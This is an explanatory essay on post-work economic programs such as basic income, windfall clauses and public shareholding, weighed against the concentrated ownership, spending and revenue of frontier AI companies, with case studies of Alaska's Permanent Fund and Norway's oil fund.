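# Post-work economic programs and the concentrated ownership of frontier AI

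## The programs compared and the three conditions they depend on

Post-work economic programs are plans for distributing income and power once most people no longer live by selling their labor. Some of their ideas go back to nineteenth-century arguments about land. Recent versions respond to artificial intelligence, particularly frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, which only a few organizations can afford to build. Anthropic, one of those organizations, has written in a policy paper that AI may become a general substitute for human labor, and that the central challenge would then be to share the gains widely. Any program for doing so has to establish who would pay people if wages stopped being most people's income, and where the money would come from.

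The labor share is the part of national income that goes to wages and other earnings from work. If a country earns $100 and its workers receive $60, the labor share is 60 percent, and the other $40 goes to the owners of capital and land. The US labor share is roughly 60 percent today, according to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models three paths to 2030. On the most extreme path, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, output is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and the labor share falls to 45 percent. In the $100 country, output would rise to $132 and workers would receive about $59, slightly less than the $60 they would have received without AI (assuming the labor share otherwise stayed at 60 percent). The owners would receive the whole gain, with their income rising from $40 to almost $73.

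Korinek and colleagues present this as a scenario and attach no probability to it. Their modest path adds only 1.6 percent to output by 2030, they leave out robotics, and they note that the measured effects on the labor market have so far been muted. Even on their extreme path, workers receive 45 percent of national income in 2030. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model a more distant scenario in which machines do every economically valuable task better than people, the labor share tends to zero, and the share of physical capital tends to one. They call this plausible, which seems about right, though some demand for human work may remain. The fair test of a post-work program is therefore whether it would pay people, and keep paying them, if machines came to do most of the work.

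### The families of program

One answer is to share out whatever work is left. The economist John Maynard Keynes, quoted by the legal scholar Dimick, wanted to "spread the bread thin on the butter" with three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. Gorz, in *Critique of Economic Reason*, argued for sharing the shrinking amount of necessary paid work equally. The political theorist Kathi Weeks gave the idea an openly anti-work form in a 2011 book. *The Problems with Work* (2014), Weeks's summary in New Labor Forum, argues that work fails as a way of allocating income because there is not enough of it, and that it takes up too much of the lives of those who have it. Weeks defends a thirty-hour week with no cut in pay, alongside a guaranteed basic income. For someone now working forty hours, the shorter week would raise hourly pay by a third, at the employer's expense.

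In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams want the left to push for as much automation as possible and to make the result livable. Srnicek's *Towards a Post-Work World* (2017) lists the demands as full automation, a three-day weekend, a universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone, without conditions) and an ethic of play. Srnicek and Williams's shorter statement for the British Labour party, IPPR's *The future isn't working*, also calls for public investment in automation technology and for new forms of ownership that spread the productivity gains. The article names no tax or asset that would fund the basic income.

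Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) goes further. An extract from the book, *Marx was a Fully Automated Luxury Communist* (2020), predicts that information, labor, energy and resources will become permanently cheaper, until useful goods and luxuries are no longer distinct. Who pays would then matter much less, because little would cost much. The underlying economic claim, quoted by UnHerd, is that production for profit begins to malfunction when supply is abundant. The book's main institutional proposal is universal basic services. Radical Philosophy's *Fully automated luxury barbarism* disputes nearly every physical premise the book relies on, from limitless solar power to asteroid mining.

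In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), Henry George proposed that the state tax away the whole rent of land, leave titles with their owners and abolish every other tax: "It is not necessary to confiscate land; it is only necessary to confiscate rent." In his chapter on method, George promises shared public benefit but does not mention an equal cash payment. Land-rent dividends, which pay out the revenue per person, are a development of his idea.

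The economist John Roemer would change who holds the shares. Under his plan in *A Future for Socialism* (1994), as summarized in the companion volume *Equal Shares* (Roemer 1996), every citizen receives an equal allotment of coupons on reaching adulthood. Coupons can buy only company shares, and they return to the state when the holder dies. Nobody may sell them or give them away, so the rich cannot buy out the poor. Current proposals for universal basic capital, which would give each person a share in productive capital and so an income from it, are similar.

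*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI firms commit in advance to donate a large part of any profits so big that only an economically transformative breakthrough in AI could have produced them. Firms have to make this commitment early, while none has a serious prospect of such profits and they expect to give up little by promising.

Under state shareholding, the government buys, receives or takes shares in AI companies, usually through a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), and spends or distributes the returns. The idea has no single founding text. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, list such funds, along with windfall clauses and universal basic capital, among the measures to prepare before labor loses its economic role. They see shares as insurance, because the public would already own part of AI if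 it became enormously profitable, without the government having built a tax system around profits that might never come.

### Rent, ownership and dilution

Whether a government can take AI income without stopping the investment that produces it depends on the kind of income. Korinek and Lockwood define the normal return as the risk-adjusted return that investors require to make a particular investment. Economic rent is anything above that. Suppose investors will build a $100 million data center only if it earns $8 million a year, and it actually earns $20 million. The normal return is $8 million and the rent is $12 million. A tax that takes half of the rent leaves the investors $14 million, so they still build. If a second data center would earn exactly $8 million, a tax that takes half of those earnings would leave $4 million, and the investors would not build it.

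Rent and the normal return on investment are hard to tell apart in practice, especially with risky technology. If ten companies each invest $100 million, and nine lose everything while one gets back $1,080 million, the winner seems to have collected nearly a billion dollars of rent. But the ten together earned 8 percent, the normal return, and a tax on the winner's apparent rent with no refund to the losers would have made the whole investment not worth making. Korinek and Lockwood raise this difficulty for taxes on business cash flow, which in theory can isolate rent, but only if the state treats losses the same way as gains.

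A government can also raise the same income by taxing a company's profits or by owning part of the company. For example, if a company worth $1,000 makes $50 a year, a 20 percent profits tax raises $10 a year, and so does a 20 percent shareholding if the company pays out all its profit. If the company instead reinvests everything, the tax still raises $10, while the shares pay no cash but become a claim on a bigger company. If investors come to expect much larger profits and the company's value rises to $3,000, the state's shares go from $200 to $600, but the tax raises no more until profits grow. Unlike a tax, shares can also carry votes.

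George thought it hardly mattered whether the state owned land or left it with its owners and taxed away the rent. Roemer (2019), in *What is socialism today?*, thinks the difference between taxing and owning matters a great deal, and observes that American politicians who identify as socialists propose tax-funded reforms while saying nothing about who owns firms. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, a capital tax close to 100 percent that funds a basic income gives the same distribution of income as equal ownership of all capital. But under the tax the old owners still hold the assets, so they have both the motive and the means to move capital abroad, understate its value and lobby for a smaller payment. George's argument still holds fairly well for land, which cannot leave the country, but it is much weaker for the profits of a software company.

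Shareholders face a separate risk, dilution, which is the fall in their percentage of a company when it issues new shares to others. A public fund that holds 10 of a company's 100 shares owns 10 percent. If the company sells 25 new shares to other investors, the fund owns 10 of 125, or 8 percent. After two more sales that each increase the number of shares by 25 percent, it owns about 5 percent. If the new shares sell at a fair price, the fund loses no money immediately, because it owns a smaller part of a company with more cash. But its share of the votes and of later growth shrinks, which is a serious loss for a fund that exists to capture that growth. A company that pays for data centers by selling stock will dilute the fund repeatedly.

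### What every program needs

All of these plans rest on three conditions: access to the AI income, state capacity, and support that lasts.

Access means that the people or institutions named in the plan either own the assets that earn the income or can reach the owners by law or contract. A windfall clause works only if the company that earns the windfall has signed it, and a country can use a profits tax only on profits within its reach. Growiec and colleagues include foreign ownership in their model and find that a country whose AI belongs to foreigners may look more equal only because the largest incomes go abroad, while having less to distribute. They also expect the income to go to different owners over time. Once AI software can do everything, they argue, software is plentiful and hardware is scarce, so the returns go to the owners of chips, data centers and robots. If they are right,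 a public stake in a company that develops models but rents its computing power could miss much of this income.

State capacity is a government's practical ability to assess, collect, manage and pay out what its laws prescribe. George chose taxation over public land ownership largely because the tax machinery already existed, whereas a state that let out land itself would invite favoritism, collusion and corruption. Taxing AI income requires more capacity, because officials have to separate rent from the normal return, value companies and trace profits through multinational accounts. Roemer's coupon scheme would need state banks to finance firms, which could no longer raise money by selling shares for cash, and someone to police illegal coupon trading. Even the windfall clause, which requires the least government involvement, needs courts that can hold a very rich company to its contract,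 and O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a company might use strategic accounting to avoid paying or simply refuse to comply.

A program needs enough support to be adopted and then kept in place. Weeks expects a basic income to attract a broad coalition, including the unemployed, unpaid carers, and employees who would bargain harder with an income behind them. The windfall clause needs only the consent of individual firms, which O'Keefe and colleagues count as an advantage over tax reform. The condition is awkward for Srnicek and Williams because the labor movement would be campaigning to end its own leverage. As Danaher (2015) points out in *Demanding a Post-Work World*, strikes have force because employers need the strikers, and full automation removes that need. Bastani's account has a related gap. The review *Aaron Bastani, 'Fully Automated Luxury Communism'* in Theory, Culture & Society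 notes that it lacks a theory of power and class struggle.

Keeping support may be harder than winning it. Growiec and colleagues warn that a basic income set at a fixed amount of money soon becomes irrelevant in a growing economy, and that capital owners would have reason to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than their profits. At the 15 percent annual growth of the extreme path to 2030, a fixed payment would shrink by half relative to the economy in about five years, even if nobody repealed it.

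| Program | Where the money comes from | What the state must be able to do | Whose support it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter hours | Employers' payrolls | Enforce working-time law | Workers whom employers still need |
| Full automation with basic income | Taxes or public assets, left open | Collect the revenue and pay everyone | A labor movement and its allies |
| Luxury communism | Output of automated industry | Provide services to all | A movement able to change ownership |
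| Land-rent dividend | Landholders | Value sites apart from buildings | A majority that can outvote landholders |
| Equal capital ownership | Company profits | Allot shares, stop their resale, direct credit | A majority that can override present shareholders |
| Windfall clause | Companies that signed | Enforce the contract | Boards and shareholders |
| State shareholding | AI companies' dividends and rising value | Value, hold and vote shares | Successive governments that do not sell |

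### Moot and dangerous programs

A program becomes moot when its target disappears, and wage taxes are the clearest example. Korinek and Lockwood show that the most a government can raise from them, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches one. If labor's share were 5 percent, even a 100 percent tax on wages that discouraged nobody from working would collect only $5 of every $100 of output. Similarly, a thirty-hour work week does nothing for someone who can't find any work.

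Other cases are open to dispute. Growiec and colleagues conclude that a token tax, which charges for AI use by the units of text or data processed, could reduce inequality at first but would become irrelevant as income moved from software to hardware. This follows from their assumption that each part of the industry earns roughly what it contributes. If a few firms can keep the price of their models far above cost, that income stays in software, where the tax applies. Korinek and Lockwood keep token taxes on consumers among their instruments for an economy without labor. A program that becomes moot may also have been worth having while it worked.

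A program is dangerous if it adds to the power it was meant to check. Suppose a state holds 20 percent of the company that makes $50 a year in profit, and pays its pensioners from the $10 it receives. A safety rule or competition ruling that halves the company's profit now costs the pensioners $5. Ministers therefore have a reason to be lenient with the company, its managers know this, and the pensioners may well take the company's side. A basic income funded by taxes on a handful of AI firms has the same weakness, and the firms can also threaten to move. Either program can pay people exactly as intended and still give the companies new leverage over the government.

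## Who owns frontier AI and what it costs to build

A business that uses an AI model pays the lab that developed it. The lab spends much of that money renting computing power from cloud companies, which in turn buy chips, buildings and electricity. Any of these companies may end up with the profit, and several of them own shares in one another. A program funded by companies that keep little of the profit will have little to distribute, however large the income from AI becomes.

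### Clouds and chip makers

The biggest builders of AI computing capacity are the hyperscalers, companies that rent out computing power from very large fleets of data centers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft lead the business, and Meta spends on a similar scale, mainly for its own products. The four together expect capital spending of $720 to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a compilation of company figures. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks they will likely spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

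| Company | Expected capital spending, 2026 | Share of the four companies' total |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | 30% |
| Google | $195–205 billion | 27% |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | 23% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 19% |

These percentages are only a rough guide to who owns the world's AI computing capacity. They leave out Chinese companies and smaller American builders, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. Its cloud division accounted for about $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter. The labs' computing needs are growing just as fast. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025, measured by the electricity it draws. Its planned Stargate sites in the United States and the United Arab Emirates would bring that to almost 10 gigawatts by the end of 2028 if builders finish them on time.

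The spending has used up most of the hyperscalers' spare cash. The four companies' free cash flow, which is what remains after operating costs and capital spending, fell to $62 billion over the past twelve months, from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, as Chittum reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). The companies can still show a profit because accountants spread a server's cost over the years it is used. Google's cloud revenue also more than doubled in a year, and Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. But a public fund that held shares in the hyperscalers today could expect little cash from them for some time.

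Much of the money goes to the makers of chips and servers. Google spent about 65 percent of its third-quarter technical infrastructure investment on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centers, which last between seven and forty. If the other three divided their spending in the same way, the four would buy roughly $475 billion of servers and networking equipment this year. That estimate is probably too high, because Amazon's spending also covers warehouses. The suppliers get paid before anyone knows whether the data centers will earn back their cost. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, reported a net profit of about $120 billion for the year to January 2026, more than half of its revenue of about $216 billion.

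### What the labs earn and lose

No lab comes close to that. The most detailed figures are Anthropic's, which it had to publish before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that first-half revenue was 13.5 times the figure a year earlier, and that the company made a net loss of $80.7 billion. Most of the loss, $72.4 billion, was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender may exchange for shares at a preset price. When the shares rise in value, so do the notes, and the company records the increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash. The operating loss was only $693 million, and operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash.

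Anthropic also reports an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion for the same six months, before the cost of paying employees in shares. Issuing those shares uses no cash, but it dilutes other shareholders' stakes, so public shareholders should count it as an expense.

A profits tax would probably have raised nothing from Anthropic in that half-year. Yet investors valued the company at $380 billion in February, $965 billion in May and about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November. In such a case, owning shares yields more than taxing profits, at least on paper. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company sold about 980 million shares at $83 and that they closed just over $97 on the first day. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. SpaceX, which also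 develops AI models, had raised $75 billion in June, when it listed at a value of $1.77 trillion.

OpenAI remains private and plans to list in 2027. *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) put its revenue at nearly $70 billion. That is presumably an annualized figure, since the company was taking in about $2 billion a month in March. A month after that article, OpenAI had reportedly raised $11 billion at a lower valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The Financial Times reported in September that OpenAI projected it would spend $278 billion more than it takes in from 2026 to 2030. It will have to raise most of that by borrowing or issuing shares, and new shares would dilute any public stake acquired earlier.

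### Suppliers that own their customers

Amazon holds 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google holds 13.4 percent (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, 2026). These shares carry no votes while the two companies hold them. Anthropic's seven founders keep control through a single share of a special class. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, but OpenAI has issued a lot of stock since.

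Amazon acquired much of its stake in Anthropic through convertible notes from 2023 and 2024. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), the notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year. At the $83 offer price, even the later notes were worth about sixteen times what Amazon paid. A state that buys into Anthropic now pays a price that already includes that growth. Amazon has converted only part of its notes, and converting the rest would raise its stake to 23.6 percent and reduce every other shareholder's percentage.

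The public offering diluted existing owners too. Alongside it, suppliers including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $26 billion of new non-voting stock, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each. The two sales created nearly 1.3 billion shares, about a tenth of all shares outstanding afterwards. A public fund that owned 10 percent of Anthropic the week before and bought no new shares would have owned about 9 percent the week after.

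Some of the money these shareholders invest returns to them as sales. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Together these commitments average about $27 billion a year, not far below Anthropic's annualized first-half revenue. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the company's valuation reflects a supplier's interest in keeping a large customer. Anthropic acknowledges conflicts of interest in its prospectus, and Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals as head of the Federal Trade Commission, still objects to them.

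If a plan to share AI income gave a public fund 10 percent of Amazon, the fund would indirectly own almost 1.5 percent of Anthropic, along with a share of Amazon's cloud business. Owning 10 percent of Anthropic would give the fund no stake in Amazon. The rise in Anthropic's value has already increased the hyperscalers' reported profits. Amazon's holdings in private companies, chiefly Anthropic, added $62.9 billion to its reported pre-tax earnings between January and September 2026, according to Lichtenberg.

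### Why newcomers struggle to enter

A lab has to pay for chips, electricity, data and specialists before it knows whether the model will sell, and then pay again for the next model. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) argues that this favors companies that already own a cloud platform and a profitable business, since they can spread the fixed cost over many services and reserve scarce processors for themselves. Revenue from a successful model also buys more computing power, which makes a better model and brings in more customers.

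Renting avoids the cost of construction, but the terms are hard for a small company to meet because cloud companies and power suppliers want customers who commit for many years. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic has at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade and must pay roughly 80 percent of that even if customers buy less than it expects. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors), a reading of company filings, describes arrangements of the kind behind this total. A separate financing company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip maker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. A new lab with no revenue would struggle to find a guarantor on that scale.

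Electricity takes even longer to arrange. The same compilation includes a twenty-year lease of roughly 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. Where the grid is crowded, a company may be unable to buy a connection at any reasonable price. Data centers used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and the Irish regulator now requires new ones to provide generation or storage equal to the most they may draw from the grid. In West London, where data centers have taken much of the local capacity, some housing developers heard in 2022 that they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. Companies that secured sites and power early therefore have an advantage that rivals can't quickly overcome, even with a better model.

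These barriers are high, but a company with large amounts of money can overcome them. Anthropic, founded only in 2021, did so by giving suppliers a large part of its shares and promising them years of future revenue.

### Which layer keeps the profit

In an October 2026 paper, Peterson calculates how much OpenAI and Anthropic would have to earn to be worth the $852 billion and $965 billion, respectively, at which investors valued them in the spring. Peterson assumes that revenue grows at a steady rate for ten years and that a certain share of it is left as cash. Because investors value a dollar received later at less than a dollar received now, the calculation reduces future cash by a yearly percentage, called the discount rate. Peterson then solves for the revenue growth rate at which the discounted cash adds up to each company's valuation.

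In the demanding case, investors apply a 15 percent discount rate and the labs eventually keep 25 percent of revenue as cash. OpenAI would then need about $1.32 trillion of revenue in the tenth year and Anthropic $1.47 trillion. OpenAI would keep $330 billion of its revenue as cash that year. If that amount then grew by 2 percent a year forever, the cash arriving after year ten would be worth about $2.6 trillion in year ten, or $640 billion today. That is three quarters of OpenAI's $852 billion price. With a 10 percent discount rate and a 40 percent cash margin, the two companies together would need $733 billion of yearly revenue instead of $2.79 trillion.

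The cases differ too widely for the calculation to show whether the prices are reasonable. Reuters reported that Anthropic forecasts $190 to $200 billion of revenue for 2028. If it reaches that, the easier target of $386 billion by year ten looks reachable, but the demanding target would still be more than seven times the 2028 forecast. The revenue requirement has also risen since spring. Peterson finds that at valuations of $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, the combined requirement would be between $1.4 trillion and $5.4 trillion. The November prices fall between the old valuations and these.

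Customers also have to spend enough on AI, and enough of that money has to reach the labs. If the world spends $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, OpenAI and Anthropic would need 56 percent of it in the demanding case and 15 percent in the easier one. If the world spends $2 trillion, the demanding case is impossible because the two companies would need more than that total.

Cloud companies also take a share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue. In 2025, 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies' online marketplaces, which charged fees of about 16 percent on those sales. Anthropic's fees to such partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, an increase equal to about a sixth of its revenue for the period. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total.

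Companies that own what is needed to turn an AI result into a product can also keep much of the gain. Peterson's example is Ginkgo Bioworks, which ran protein-making experiments that an OpenAI model had proposed. The partners reported cutting the production cost of one protein system by 40 percent, and Ginkgo now sells a related product. Nobody has disclosed whether OpenAI gets a share. The robot maker Figure went further and developed its own models because it needed closer control of the software than OpenAI could offer.

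The labs are trying to move into these businesses. OpenAI owns a stake in Thrive Holdings and a majority of a new company that installs AI for customers. OpenAI's finance chief has also proposed charging for scientific results or taking payments from licenses. The income from these businesses would have to be huge to matter. The consulting firm Accenture generated $10.9 billion of free cash flow in its 2025 financial year, about 3 percent of what either lab needs each year in the demanding case. Discoveries such as new drugs might earn far more, but nobody can yet estimate how much.

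A hypothetical sale shows how a plan aimed at the labs could fail. A customer pays $100 for a lab's model through a cloud marketplace, and the cloud company keeps $16. The lab spends $60 of the remaining $84 on rented computing and $24 on staff and everything else, leaving no profit. A public fund that owns half the lab's shares therefore receives nothing, and a windfall clause the lab has signed is not triggered. The cloud company still gets its fee and any profit on the $60, and the chip maker has already profited from selling the chips. A tax on the $100 sale would raise money, but it would miss royalties from a drug the lab helped discover. A shareholder in the lab would benefit from those royalties.

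Current evidence partly supports the prediction by Growiec and colleagues that most of the income will go to hardware, since Nvidia is extremely profitable and Anthropic is still losing money. Investors evidently expect that to change, because they value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. A public fund that holds shares in chip makers, cloud companies and labs doesn't need to know who is right, but it needs much more money than a fund that buys into one lab.

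### What governments are building

The United States has most of the leading companies and supports them through spending and tax law. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in subsidies for chip manufacturing and created a 25 percent tax credit for chip factories, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025. The 2025 tax law also lets companies deduct the full cost of servers in the year they buy them, so a company that keeps expanding can put off much of its tax bill. A July 2025 executive order speeds up federal permits for large data centers.

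Subsidies can turn into public ownership. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chip maker Intel, largely in exchange for grants it had already promised. But Intel sells few of the chips that AI labs use, so the stake gives the public little of the income described above.

China has tried to build its own supply of chips, partly through a state investment fund whose third phase, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). It has plenty of energy for data centers but is still short of chips. Huawei, its leading maker of AI chips, produces far fewer than Nvidia, and they are less efficient. The Chinese state already owns part of the country's chip industry, but it has invested to build factories, and paying citizens a dividend would be a separate decision.

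In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", which are large computing centers. By comparison, Google alone spent $51 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The centers would let European researchers and companies run models without renting from an American cloud provider. But if the centers use American chips, much of the money will go to the most profitable companies in the supply chain, whose owners are mostly outside Europe.

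### Will the concentration last?

The lead among the labs has changed quickly. Anthropic's annualized sales rose from a little over $5 billion in August 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, while OpenAI's were about $24 billion in March 2026. The comparison is rough because the two companies may count sales through cloud partners differently. But no lab's position looks secure, so a program written around one named company could easily be tied to the wrong one.

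Prices are falling too. On the cloud company Vercel's platform, the amount of text processed by OpenAI's models nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but its value at published prices rose by only about 15 percent, so the average price per unit of text fell by roughly 40 percent in a month. Part of that drop could come from customers choosing cheaper models, and one platform may not be typical. The figures are still good evidence that a lab can sell far more without earning much more, particularly as customers can switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

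The evidence of competition is much weaker for the companies that supply cloud computing and chips. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that competing models may run on the same cloud or the same make of chip, so a choice of models does not mean a choice of infrastructure. Anthropic can play Amazon and Google off against each other to some extent, but its minimum payments bind it to both into the 2030s. Google now sells its own chips to other companies, which gives Nvidia real competition. If Google succeeds, some income will move to it from Nvidia but stay within the same small group of companies.

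A financial crash would be more disruptive. American telecommunications companies raised their yearly capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion by 2002. WorldCom and Global Crossing failed, but the fiber-optic cables later carried much of the internet's traffic. Marciniak notes that AI chips age much faster than cable, and that today's builders are profitable companies with large cash flows. The second point is less reassuring now that their free cash flow has fallen by 70 percent in a year. Investors are also nervous. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $500 billion of market value in a day in October after disappointing results. In a crash, a public fund that had bought shares at 2026 prices would take a heavy loss, and whoever still had cash could buy the data centers cheaply.

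## Alaska and Norway: public funds built on one industry

People who want a public AI fund usually cite Alaska's Permanent Fund and Norway's oil fund, and Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a public half share in AI companies draws on Alaska's example. Both governments collected cash from oil companies that were already profitable, or soon would be, and initially invested it in other things rather than oil shares. A fund that held AI shares at 2026 prices would do almost the opposite, because its value would depend on the AI industry itself.

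### Alaska's dividend

Alaska owns the land under its largest oil fields, and the companies that drill there pay it royalties, a share of the value of the oil. In November 1976, Alaskans voted by 75,588 to 38,518 for a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of these royalties and similar payments into a permanent fund. The state may invest the principal but not spend it. The first deposit was only $734,000, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Historical Timeline of the Fund and APFC*. Legislators spent four years debating whether to use the fund for investment or as a development bank for the local economy. They chose investment, and in 1980 set up a corporation with six trustees to protect the fund from political influence. The corporation now invests the fund around the world.

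The first dividend, $1,000 per person, followed in 1982. An ordinary state law sets the formula. Officials add up the fund's income over the past five years, take 21 percent of the total and set aside half of that for dividends. If the fund earned $5 billion a year, the five-year total would be $25 billion and $2.625 billion would go to dividends, or about $4,375 for each of 600,000 residents before some deductions. Using five years of income keeps one bad year from eliminating the payment.

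No dividend since 2015 has followed the formula. In 2016 the legislature approved the full amount, $2,052 per person, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, which left $1,022 (Ballotpedia, *Alaska Ballot Proposition 2, Permanent Fund Amendment (1976)*). Legislators sued, and the Alaska Supreme Court (2017) ruled that the 1976 amendment did not exempt the dividend from the normal budget process, so the legislature has to approve the money every year and the governor can veto it. In the 1990s Representative Alan Austerman had told an Alaska Legislature committee that keeping the formula in ordinary law would let later legislatures adjust it if the market crashed. The market was fine in 2016, but oil revenue had collapsed and the state needed the money for its budget.

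| Year | Payment per person | Part labeled energy relief |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 | $662 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | none |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | none |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 |

The payment fell by 70 percent between 2022 and 2025, and investment losses don't explain the drop. The fund was worth $91.9 billion in mid-2026 after a return of 12.4 percent for the year. Since 2018, a state law has allowed the legislature to withdraw about 5 percent of the fund's average value each year for both public services and dividends, so a larger dividend now leaves less for schools and roads. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) puts the fund's contribution at about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue, the money legislators can spend as they choose. The state drew $4.0 billion for the current budget year. *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents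 $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) implies that the dividend, excluding energy relief, costs about $600 million, or 15 percent of that withdrawal.

Alaska's constitution bars legislators from spending the Permanent Fund's principal, but they can spend its accumulated earnings. The fund earned a record $8.2 billion in the last budget year, and for the second year in a row the state moved none of its earnings into the principal to offset inflation, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). Without such transfers or large new royalties, inflation reduces the principal's real value.

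Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied the dividend's effect on work in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before 1982. The share of people with a job did not change noticeably, while the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu suggest that recipients' extra spending created jobs, which offset any tendency to work less. This is good evidence that a small unconditional payment does not make people quit, but it is limited evidence about the effects of a payment large enough to replace wages, which a post-work program would need.

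In *Resource rents, universal basic income, and poverty among Alaska's Indigenous peoples* (2018), Matthew Berman found that the dividend substantially reduced poverty among rural Alaska Native families, though by less over time. He reconstructed family incomes from household data because official statistics record the dividend badly. Cuts to the dividend do the most harm to poor families like these. The 2016 veto cost a family of four $4,120, which is a tenth of an income of $41,200 and a fiftieth of an income of $206,000. In *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* (2026), Keithley also argues that funding the government through dividend cuts hurts poorer families most.

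### Norway's tax, fields and fund

Norway takes a much larger share of oil profits than Alaska takes in royalties, and Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues* explains how. Of every $100 of profit, ordinary company tax takes $22 and a special petroleum tax takes 71.8 percent of the remaining $78, or $56, which leaves the company with $22. Companies still drill because Norway also shares their costs. Since 2022 they have been able to deduct investments immediately under the special tax, and the state pays them the tax value of any losses. This treats gains and losses equally, as Korinek and Lockwood say a tax on economic rent needs to do.

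The state also owns parts of the oil fields, under a system called the State's Direct Financial Interest. It pays its share of each field's investment and running costs and receives the same share of the income. These holdings were worth 1.41 trillion kroner, about $150 billion, in a valuation the Norwegian government published in August 2026, according to OE Digital's *Norwegian Oil Licenses Value at $150b*. The state also owns 67 percent of Equinor, the country's largest oil company. The government forecast 521 billion kroner of oil income for 2026, with about 58 percent coming from taxes and fees, 37 percent from its shares in the fields and 5 percent from Equinor's dividend.

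These sources fall by different amounts in a bad year. According to Statistics Norway, total oil income dropped from 257 billion kroner in 2019 to 107 billion in 2020. Petroleum tax receipts fell by 79 percent, partly because of temporary tax relief, while income from the fields fell by 42 percent and Equinor's dividend by 25 percent. Owning part of an industry as well as taxing it gives a government some protection, though all three sources still fell.

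All of this money goes into the oil fund, formally the Government Pension Fund Global. Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the fund under rules from the finance ministry and may invest it only outside Norway. The fund owns shares in more than 7,000 companies in nearly 70 countries, and on September 30, 2026 it was worth 22,014 billion kroner (about $2.3 trillion), according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). It now grows mainly through investment returns rather than oil money. In 2025 it earned 2,400 billion kroner on its investments and received a little over 300 billion in new money from the state, according to European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management*.

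Under the spending rule, the government may withdraw on average no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, so that the capital lasts. Norway set this limit at 4 percent in 2001 and has since cut it to 3 percent. The government aims for about 2.7 percent in normal years, to leave room for larger withdrawals in recessions. Its proposed 2027 budget would withdraw 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7 percent, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026).

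Norway's withdrawal from its fund comes to roughly $11,500 per resident. It pays for pensions, hospitals and other public spending, and residents receive no check. Alaska withdraws about $5,400 per resident, and most of that also goes to public services.

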